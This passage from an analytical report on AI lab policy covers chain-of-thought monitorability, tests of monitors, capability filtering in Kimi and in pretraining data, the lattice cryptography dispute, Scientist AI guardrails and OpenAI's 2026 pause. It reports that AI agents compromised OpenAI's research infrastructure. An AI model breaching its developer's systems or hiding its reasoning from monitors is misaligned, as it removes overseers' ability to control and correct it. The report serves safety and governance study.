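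Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the result as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their designs readable, yet each may fear losing to one that doesn't. Some invented payoffs for two labs show how this works, with higher numbers being better:

| | B stays readable | B uses latent reasoning |
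|---|---|---|
| **A stays readable** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 5, B: 12 |
| **A uses latent reasoning** | A: 12, B: 5 | A: 8, B: 8 |

A does better by switching whether B stays readable (12 instead of 10) or switches too (8 instead of 5). B reasons the same way, so both switch and get 8, when they could have had 10 by both staying readable. Good intentions don't help much here, and the labs would need an agreement or a law that penalized switching.

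The problem is easier to solve if the tax is smaller. Suppose a lab that switched alone got 9 instead of 12. Each lab would then prefer to stay readable as long as it believed the other would too, so trustworthy information about each other's designs might be enough to keep both from switching. However, a lab that believed a false rumour that its rival had switched would switch as well. Delaney and colleagues likewise argue that the kind of coordination needed depends on the size of the tax, and they recommend that governments prepare ways to verify compliance whatever its size.

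### Ceilings, early tests and reading internal activity

A lab could set a ceiling on opaque serial depth and reject any design above it. This is easy to apply because Google DeepMind has released a program that estimates a model's depth from its code in seconds, although its estimates for Gemma 3 were about 28% higher than careful hand calculations. Ordinary models get deeper only slowly, so a ceiling could leave them plenty of room to grow and still exclude designs that reason in numbers for thousands of steps.

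The ceiling should apply to total depth rather than the number of loops, because a model that runs 60 layers twice is no deeper than a standard model with 120. Some designs can vary the number of loops, so the ceiling should cover the largest number the model will use in practice. Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, so that outsiders can compare models without learning trade secrets. A lab might set the ceiling at twice the depth of an open 60-layer model, which would allow four loops of 20 layers (120 steps) but not five (140).

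Nobody knows at what depth monitoring fails, so any depth ceiling is partly arbitrary. A ceiling would also miss agents that send each other internal numbers instead of written messages, which can make their communication unreadable while adding little depth. The lab would need a separate rule for such agents.

Early tests could make the ceiling less arbitrary. Redwood Research, which wants companies to publish a policy on such designs, notes that a hard-to-monitor architecture is easier to abandon early in its development. A lab that stops at that stage loses a prototype and a few months of work. Once a flagship product depends on the design, going back means another pretraining run and probably a worse or more expensive model for customers. The lab could run the paired comparison of looped and standard models at several sizes, and drop the looped design if its ability to reason without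 text grew much faster than its overall ability. Tests on small models could still miss this effect, because it might appear only at a scale where the design is already hard to abandon.

A lab could also accept that readable reasoning will fade and focus on reading the network's internal activity. This would let it use whatever design works best. It may have little choice in the long run, if OpenAI is right that better pretraining alone makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI is already investigating monitors that read internal activity. It has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it didn't say what the limit is.

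These methods cannot yet adequately replace the chain of thought, which OpenAI still relies on to study Astra. Giving up the chain of thought early would also make a replacement harder to build, since researchers can now check what a tool finds inside a network against what the model wrote. Delaney and colleagues want outside researchers to work on monitoring for the next generation of designs in case the effort to preserve the current ones fails. That risk is a good reason to fund the work now, but not to abandon readable designs before that monitoring succeeds.

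A lab could combine the options by keeping its ceiling until a new monitor performs well enough in tests to justify raising it. The lab would plant 1,000 known cases of misbehaviour in the work of its current model and count how many its existing monitors catch. Then it would repeat the test on a deeper prototype, using the new monitor. If the existing monitors caught 900 cases and the new one caught 600, the lab would keep its ceiling and leave the deeper model as a prototype.

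## Deciding to leave a capability out

A lab that leaves a prototype on the shelf can come back to it later. It can also try to stop its models from ever gaining a particular ability, usually because attackers would benefit from it more than anyone else. It has several ways to do this:

- remove text about the subject from the training data;
- leave tasks that exercise the ability out of RL;
- restrict research on the subject to a few people;
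- build a system that answers questions but has no goals of its own.

Giving a subject low priority isn't enough, since OpenAI's models became very good at mathematics without the company focusing on it.

Leaving a capability out matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this once it publishes the weights, and users can train the model to stop refusing more easily than they can teach it a capability it never learned.

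### Moonshot's cuts to hacking skills

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of domains.

As Moonshot expanded its training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It also tested a version trained with both left in to measure the effect of removing them.

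In the test, an agent gets the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. The scores in the middle column below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column roughly estimates the chance of success on a single attempt, assuming that all tasks are equally hard and that K3 also had three attempts.

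| Model | Tasks solved | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 54% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 43% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts took away 9.5 of those points:

share of the gain undone = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%, or about a sixth

That may understate the effect, because a model that already solves nearly everything has little room to score higher. Measured by the chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the cuts undid more than a quarter of the gain, though most of the gain remained on either measure.

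This is probably because hacking is largely ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, try something and fix what went wrong. Debugging tasks train the same skills, even if they never mention security. A lab that removed every hacking task could therefore still make a model better at hacking by improving its coding.

But general coding ability may not account for all of the remaining gain. Moonshot's filter may have missed some security material. The company also started from a finished K3, so it could not remove anything K3 had learned in pretraining. A lab that filtered its data from the beginning might keep more of the capability out.

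K3 was weak at hacking, possibly by accident. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation in which K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggested that K3 had been trained partly on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, which would have contained little about hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. If that is right, the gap in K3's skills lasted about three months, until Moonshot scaled up its reinforcement learning.

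### Whether the cuts met Moonshot's goal

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more limited aim than making the model harmless. Moonshot says the released model stayed behind the best closed models. On the company's test, it also scored below DeepSeek's rival open model, at 85.7%, whereas the version without the cuts to hacking ability would have scored above it.

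Outside tests are less reassuring. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the Cyber Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 41% for K3. A DeepSeek model from the same family as the one Moonshot used for comparison scored 57%. On CyberGym, another security test, Kimi's score rose from 58% to 95%.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on such tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held.

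Moonshot therefore seems to have kept to its rule, but the rule's limit rises whenever a closed model gets better at hacking, so open models can become much more dangerous while always staying a few months behind. The delay still helps defenders, who can use the closed models in the meantime to find and fix flaws, though it helps less with software that nobody maintains.

Someone who downloads Kimi could also try to train the missing skill back in. Judging by Moonshot's uncut version, this could raise the score to about 90%. Running RL on a model with nearly 3 trillion weights takes far more money and expertise than most criminals have, though a government could probably do it.

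Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital might prefer a model it can run privately to one that sends its code to another company. The cuts make the model less useful to such a hospital, because an agent that can prove a flaw is exploitable helps it decide what to repair first. Moonshot could have given the uncut version only to organisations it had checked, but that would have meant not publishing those weights.

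### Removing knowledge before pretraining

Knowledge about biological weapons may be easier to leave out than hacking skills, because it includes specific facts that appear in relatively few documents. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch.

The filter used a list of terms drawn from 24,453 scientific papers on worrying areas of biology. A program flagged training documents that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version had a small language model check the flagged documents from the final stage and put back the harmless ones, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for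 training.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no clear loss on tests of other knowledge and common sense.

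The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the papers themselves. The models resisted this for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to break some of those safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

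O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not much for a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so running one for longer would cost little. They think good training material would be harder to get, because the question set and its papers cost over $200,000 to produce and actual weapons knowledge would be even harder to collect.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models did well on questions about a paper when they were given its abstract, so an agent with a search engine could look up much of what the filter had removed. An attacker could also find such accessible information without AI, but the agent might explain it or combine it with other sources. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text about dangerous biology, made the models worse at using the abstracts, but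 it failed when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the abstracts.

A lab that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the knowledge, then giving it access to a database containing that knowledge only when it works with trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get full help, while an anonymous user would get a model that doesn't know the answers.

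Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a smaller result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed those above a threshold, then trained pairs of models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered data. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

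share removed = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

Filtering did not significantly lower scores on tests of chemistry, biology, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy. The unfiltered model contained little knowledge about weapons, so the experiment provides less evidence about how well filtering would work on a model that contained a lot. It also did not test whether further training could restore the knowledge.

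When Anthropic's researchers compared filters for training data, a large model with written instructions was the best at sorting sample documents. But when they added it as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions instead of lower. They suspect that their sample documents, which an AI had written, were too unlike real training data. A lab should therefore judge a filter by training a small model on the filtered data, and not just by how well it sorts examples.

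Filters can also be designed to keep more of the useful material. *Deep Ignorance* discards a whole document for a few worrying passages, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens. For the same reduction in the unwanted ability, this does less damage to the wanted ones. Token filtering also worked better as the researchers used more compute. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model could match a filtered one on the unwanted subject with a seven-thousandth of the compute. That is a good sign for frontier models, although they are vastly larger than any model in these studies.

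Filtering doesn't work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because the models had never learned to recognise it. They suspect that filtering works on precise facts but not on general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking is neither a precise fact nor a general tendency, but Moonshot's result suggests that general skills can replace much of what a filter removes.

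Some companies already filter their training data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. Outsiders rarely learn more than that, and Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, called the companies "incredibly secretive."

### The cryptography dispute

A filter controls what a model learns from existing text, so it can't do much about attacks that nobody has discovered yet. A model good enough at mathematics may work out those attacks itself. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do about such discoveries in cryptography.

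On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography is encryption that relies on hard problems about many-dimensional grids. Governments and companies are adopting it because large quantum computers could break older methods. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. A computer checked the proofs.

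The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem, but faster than any fixed power of that size. For a problem of size *n* = 1,024, an exponential method might take 2ⁿ = 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while one that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps would need 2¹⁰⁰, which is still far too many to run.

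A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises everyone to keep moving to the new methods. On 3 December, the US standards agency said it remained confident in its standards.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with it.

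The companies replied on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. These steps limit who can see the results and what customers can do, but they don't remove the ability from the models. Anyone who stole the weights, or an employee with access to a version without the safeguards, could still use a model to search for the same weaknesses.

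### Why attack and defence need the same research

Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that an encryption method is secure. They come to trust it after many people have tried to break it and failed. Looking for an attack and checking for security are therefore the same work, and no one knows in advance what they will find. Claude's results included both an attack and evidence of security. A lab that had banned its models from looking for attacks might also have lost some of the evidence of security.

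Whether discovering a flaw in an encryption method helps or harms people depends largely on how many already use the method. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, in about an hour on a single processor core. Hardly anyone relied on SIKE yet, so their attack saved people from adopting it. An equally effective attack on the encryption that banks use today would put many people at risk until the banks replaced it, which could take years.

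The NSA's reported request makes the most sense for encryption that is already in wide use. If models find weaknesses faster than organisations can replace their systems, a spy could steal any new finding while the weak systems are still running. But not looking for weaknesses is also risky, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method of breaking them appears. People who don't know their encryption is weak will keep using it and expose more messages over time.

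The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) but opposed slowing the research, mainly because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If others will find the same weaknesses, a pause would mostly delay the people who want to fix them.

An older case offers some support to both sides. In the 1970s, IBM's designers discovered a powerful technique now called differential cryptanalysis and strengthened the US Data Encryption Standard against it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the technique secret for more than fifteen years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. Meanwhile, designers elsewhere who didn't know about it published weaker ciphers, such as Japan's FEAL. Such a secret would probably not last as long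 now that several companies have models that can do advanced mathematics.

The NSA's two jobs, protecting American systems and breaking into foreign ones, can also conflict. A small team working with the agency might face pressure to leave some weaknesses unrepaired. An independent panel could reduce that risk by setting a date for each finding to become public.

A lab could restrict the most dangerous part of AI cryptography research without stopping the rest. It could avoid using its models to look for flaws in widely used encryption unless the maintainers have agreed to fix what the models find. It could still test encryption methods that few people have adopted and look for proofs of security. A full pause would free compute that the lab might well put into some other capability.

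### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes leaving out goals rather than a particular subject. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that highly capable agents could start pursuing their own aims, such as self-preservation, and that people might then be unable to stop them. They want developers to build a "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without trying to change it.

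The system would have two parts. One would come up with theories that could explain the available data and estimate how likely each theory is to be true. The other would use these theories to answer questions. Instead of betting everything on its favourite theory, it would average over all of them:

chance of an answer = sum over theories of (chance the theory is true × chance of the answer if it is)

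One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent takes an action, the system estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and a separate rule blocks it if the chance is too high. For example, suppose an agent tries to delete some old files. The system assigns a 90% probability to the theory that nobody needs them, under which the chance of harm is 1%, and a 10% probability to the theory that another program depends on them, under which the chance of harm is 40%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, so a rule with a 2% limit would block the deletion. If the system had used only the more probable theory, it would have estimated 1%, and the rule would have allowed the deletion.

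Bengio and colleagues worry that current chatbots acquire human-like aims and reasons to deceive from learning to imitate and please people. The Scientist AI they propose would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain. If many web pages recommended a medicine, it would have to consider both that the medicine might work and that the manufacturer might have paid for the pages.

The main objection to leaving out agency is that users can add it themselves. Someone could ask a question-answering system which step is most likely to achieve a goal, have a simple program carry out that step, report the result to the system and ask again. The system would still have no goals, but the combination would act like an agent. The system's developer could refuse such questions or limit how many a user may ask in a row, but neither measure would help if the model's weights became public.

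Many customers may also prefer an agent from the start. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that agents have an economic advantage because they can act without waiting for a person, and that they can learn more efficiently because they choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. The popularity of coding agents supports the economic argument. A lab that sold only question-answering systems would probably lose customers to a competitor that sold agents.

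Bengio's proposal doesn't require everyone to give up agents, because a Scientist AI could supervise agents that already exist. But it would need to understand their work about as well as they do, or it would underestimate the harm from plans it couldn't follow. It would also have to run on a practical amount of compute. If each check took as much compute as the step itself, checking every step would double the total, so a lab might check only actions that are hard to undo.

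## Whether one company can favor some capabilities over others

If a lab spent its next year building a Scientist AI instead of stronger agents, the choice would lower risk only under three conditions. The lab would have to build a system that understands the world well without also producing a good agent. The chips and staff it took from agents would have to go to the new system and stay there. And rivals would have to refrain from building the same agents a few months later.

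### Abilities that come apart and abilities that don't

Programming and hacking are hard to separate. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro undid only about a sixth of the model's gain in hacking. OpenAI saw the two abilities rise together in Astra, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity in one round of tests.

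Other abilities depend more on what a lab pays attention to. *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, retells a *TIME* cover story in which OpenAI admits that it fell behind on coding products. Its models did well on leaderboards, but the company had neglected what working programmers need, such as an agent that can resume an interrupted task or combine many files. Anthropic had concentrated on those customers and won many of them. The two labs' models had similar general ability but different practical skills because the labs had different priorities.

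Dangerous knowledge may fall somewhere between these cases. Thinking Machines, an AI startup that publishes open-weight models, says it is researching how to "decouple intelligence from dangerous capability", according to Clark in *Import AI 468*. The company treats this as an unsolved problem.

A lab has more control over how it builds a model than over which abilities develop together. It can avoid grading the chain of thought, or make agents stop before they publish anything, without changing much about what the model knows. It may have to accept some loss of performance to keep the model monitorable, known as a monitorability tax, but it doesn't have to separate two skills that depend on the same knowledge.

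### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's response to its own security failure is the best evidence on whether resources stay where a company puts them. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down its container service, which runs the closed-off environments where models execute code during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company also paused runs in its research clusters if a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

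OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Astra-class models still used some RL compute between 20 July and 6 August, but most of that compute went to testing the new safety and security measures. According to 爱范儿, the company admitted that it had a warning tool that monitored chains of thought, but had not switched it on because it underestimated its models.

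On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. It moved the model into more secure environments, paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and had monitors watch every use of Astra as an agent. Eleven days later, the company's largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

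### Where the compute went

OpenAI reported that compute use by Astra-class models fell by "a further 59.2 percent" in the week after the August restrictions, while compute use by other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

These three numbers are enough to work out how much of the compute Astra had before the restrictions. Let *a* be Astra's share and *b* the share of all other models:

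0.172 × *b* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

This makes *b* about 2.93 times *a*, so Astra had roughly a quarter of the total. On a scale where the total before 7 August is 100 units:

| | Before 7 August | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

OpenAI calls this pattern consistent with substitution, the movement of compute withheld from one research direction into another.

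OpenAI appears to have changed direction. Astra's share of the compute fell from about 25% to 11% within a week, and the company held back its most ambitious run while it was trying to catch up with Anthropic in revenue. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. When it moved Astra workloads into the new environments, it started with safety and alignment work. The company writes that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

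One can also conclude that it hardly slowed down, because the total fell by only about 2% and Astra reached customers 27 days after the restrictions began. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* states that the compute "moved rather than stopped", and that this is what a safety restriction achieved in a company that wanted it to work.

These readings are compatible, because a lab can change what it works on while working just as hard. The effect on safety depends on how researchers used the 12.8 units, and OpenAI doesn't say. If researchers used them to build better monitors, they made the pause more valuable, but if they tested new training methods on a weaker model, they may have sped up Astra's successors, since a method that works on one model often works on the next.

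The figures cover only one week and the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, so they leave out pretraining. Some of the 17.2% rise may have come from teams resuming work after the July shutdown, which they would have done without any restrictions on Astra. Astra's compute had also fallen sharply before 7 August, so the later 59.2% fall understates its total decline since July. If it had hypothetically halved by then, the further fall would have left it at about 20% of its July level.

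Monitoring may slow OpenAI down more than the restrictions did. The company estimates that its new monitors use about 20% as much compute as the model activity they check. With a fixed supply of chips, 120 units of compute would support only 100 units of monitored work, a cut of about 17%. The monitors also continue to use this compute after a pause ends.

A pause may change less than it seems if the lab resumes training from the same model. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, repeats a claim by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that OpenAI kept training the model that had broken into its systems instead of going back to an earlier checkpoint. If so, training may have continued to strengthen habits the model had picked up during the break-in. Clark works for a rival and admits he has no inside knowledge, but he asked OpenAI to say publicly what it had done.

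### Giving freed resources a destination

Labs can move resources from one project to another and keep them there when their leaders want to. OpenAI cut back its Sora video generator, a partnership with Disney and a separate web browser, and gave the compute and teams to its coding agent, Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that one frontier company moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. In both cases, managers chose where people would go before taking them off their old work.

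The August restrictions on Astra were different because they barred researchers from using their chips for certain work and left them to find other uses. A lab could avoid this by deciding how to use the freed chips before it restricts a model. It would list the safety experiments that are ready to run and reserve the chips for them, leaving the chips idle if none are ready. Idle chips are expensive, so managers would have a good reason to prepare the list early.

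A lab that wants to slow down rather than change direction has to limit its total compute for capability research, because restricting one model isn't enough. OpenAI similarly writes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how best to use compute affected by new controls.

### What a rival would do anyway

Even a lab that controls its resources perfectly may have little effect on the world. In the earlier example, Projects A and B would each bring a danger forward from month 24 to month 18 and also speed up the safeguard against it.

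If a rival will reach the danger in month 20 whatever the lab does, either project brings the danger forward by only 2 months, rather than the 6 it seemed to.

| | Danger arrives (month) | Safeguard arrives (month) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project, no rival | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| No project, rival continues | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Project A | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Project B | 18 | 26 | 8 |

The rival makes Project A look better, because the lab would otherwise face a gap of 10 months. It also turns Project B from a bad idea into a good one. Project B widened the gap from 6 months to 8 when the lab was alone, but with the rival it narrows the gap from 10 months to 8.

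According to the replaceability argument, if someone else would soon do the same thing, a lab should count only the difference it makes itself. Pachocki's case for pursuing recursive self-improvement depends on this argument. It is sound but limited. A lab that ignored its rivals could give up a useful safety project to try to prevent a danger that would arise anyway.

But a lab rarely knows what its rivals will do. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival reaches the danger in month 20 and a 50% chance that nobody else does until month 24, its project brings the danger forward by an average of (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 6) = 4 months. People who want to pursue a project may also be too ready to believe that somebody else would do it.

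### When the argument fails

Every lab can use this argument. If two labs both plan to reach the danger in month 18, each can truthfully say that its own project makes no difference, because the other would get there at the same time. But together they bring the danger forward by 6 months, and neither takes responsibility for the change.

Rivals also respond to what a lab does. Pacing the Frontier (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress. If the rival is hurrying towards month 20 only because it expects the lab to race, it might return to month 24 if the lab visibly held back. The lab would then be responsible for all 6 months.

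Methods spread as well. In a cybersecurity plan from April 2026, OpenAI wrote that advanced capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly" as techniques spread and competitors adapt. Rivals can read a lab's papers, hire its staff or train on its models' outputs. Sometimes they only need to see that something works. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published the method. DeepSeek might have developed R1 anyway, but OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models were worth investing in.

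In the months example, the rival might take until month 23 if it couldn't learn from the lab's success. The lab's project would then account for 5 of the 6 months, because it also sped up the rival.

Precautions can also spread from one company to another. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. California later required such frameworks by law. A leading company can show that a precaution is practical, which makes it harder for others to claim otherwise.

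Competition with China raises the same questions. Axios quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei is more moderate. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" of US companies over authoritarian regimes. If that lead were six months, US companies could slow down by up to six months in total before Chinese projects pulled ahead.

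That limit may be too strict, because the lead depends partly on what US companies do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Chinese labs are close to the frontier partly because they use smuggled chips and access American compute through foreign data centers. Some Chinese labs may also train on the outputs of American models. A lab that depends on copying will slow down when the leader does, at least until it learns to make advances on its own. US companies could therefore have more time than their current lead suggests, though nobody knows how much more.

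### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic once tried to hold back on its own. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to "advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also wanted to be careful about demonstrating what frontier models could do. It never promised to stop building frontier models, because it thought safety researchers needed them.

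OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off a commercial race. Anthropic released Claude the following March, after judging that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A year later, it launched Claude 3 Opus and said the model beat its competitors on most common benchmarks. Some critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, though its published statement had promised only to be careful.

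The cost of frontier research probably made the early position hard to keep. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had studied scaling when models cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and predicted that the trends would hold for models costing up to $10 billion. A company that expects to need billions of dollars has to attract investors and customers, most of whom want the best model available.

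By 2026, Anthropic's policy was to lead in AI. *Competition*, from the anonymous website Frontier Voices, says that in February the company dropped the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise about which models it would not train. A later Anthropic policy paper argued that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". 爱范儿, citing *TIME*, reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year in August, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI.

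This history partly supports the replaceability argument. Anthropic held Claude back, and the race began anyway. But if Anthropic had released a chatbot in summer 2022, the race might have started a few months earlier. The company may have delayed the race at considerable sacrifice to itself, though nobody can tell by how long. Anthropic also kept its restraint mostly private until it was over, so rivals had little chance to do the same.

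### What game theory adds

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, start from this exchange and ask what makes such coordination difficult.

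In one model, two identical firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends only on the more advanced firm, and it disappears once both have stopped.

A firm weighs the extra profit from developing AI further against the chance of losing everything. Suppose another year of development would raise its profits by 6% if it had no rival, and by 10% if it were level with a rival that had stopped developing. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises steadily by 2 percentage points a year. A single firm would stop after three years, when the yearly risk reached 6%. Two firms might continue for up to five years, when it reached 10%. The total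 chance of disaster would be about 9% with one firm and up to 22% with two.

That result assumes each firm instantly sees the other stop. If the news takes too long, both firms may keep going until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops gets no quick response from the other. With faster news, both always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second. The average overshoot is then at most roughly proportional to the delay, so halving the delay roughly halves the limit.

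Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about whether the rival is rational or would never stop under any circumstances. They study a case in which both firms would already prefer to stop if the other did too. The outcome depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- With low trust, both firms always race until disaster.
- With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
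- With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever.

At intermediate levels of trust, greater transparency can make companies less likely to stop. A company loses little by waiting if it will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, but if both wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes the better choice again only when companies learn of each other's decisions fast enough. A partial monitoring scheme could therefore do harm if it gave companies just enough information to encourage waiting.

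The model's assumptions limit how well it applies to real labs. It has two firms, but there are more than two frontier companies, and the ones that trust each other least may decide the outcome. It gives both firms the same known estimate of the risk, while real researchers disagree widely about it. It also treats stopping as a single visible act, which is unrealistic. In OpenAI's August figures, total compute in use fell by about 2%, so an observer who counted only that might have missed the restrictions entirely.

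In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that stopping is final. In their model, firms can slow down, pause and resume, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. The firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high, without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

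In the simplest version, where the risk is the same at any distance, pacing together pays both firms at least as much as racing together when

yearly risk of disaster ≥ (1 − *g*) × *m*

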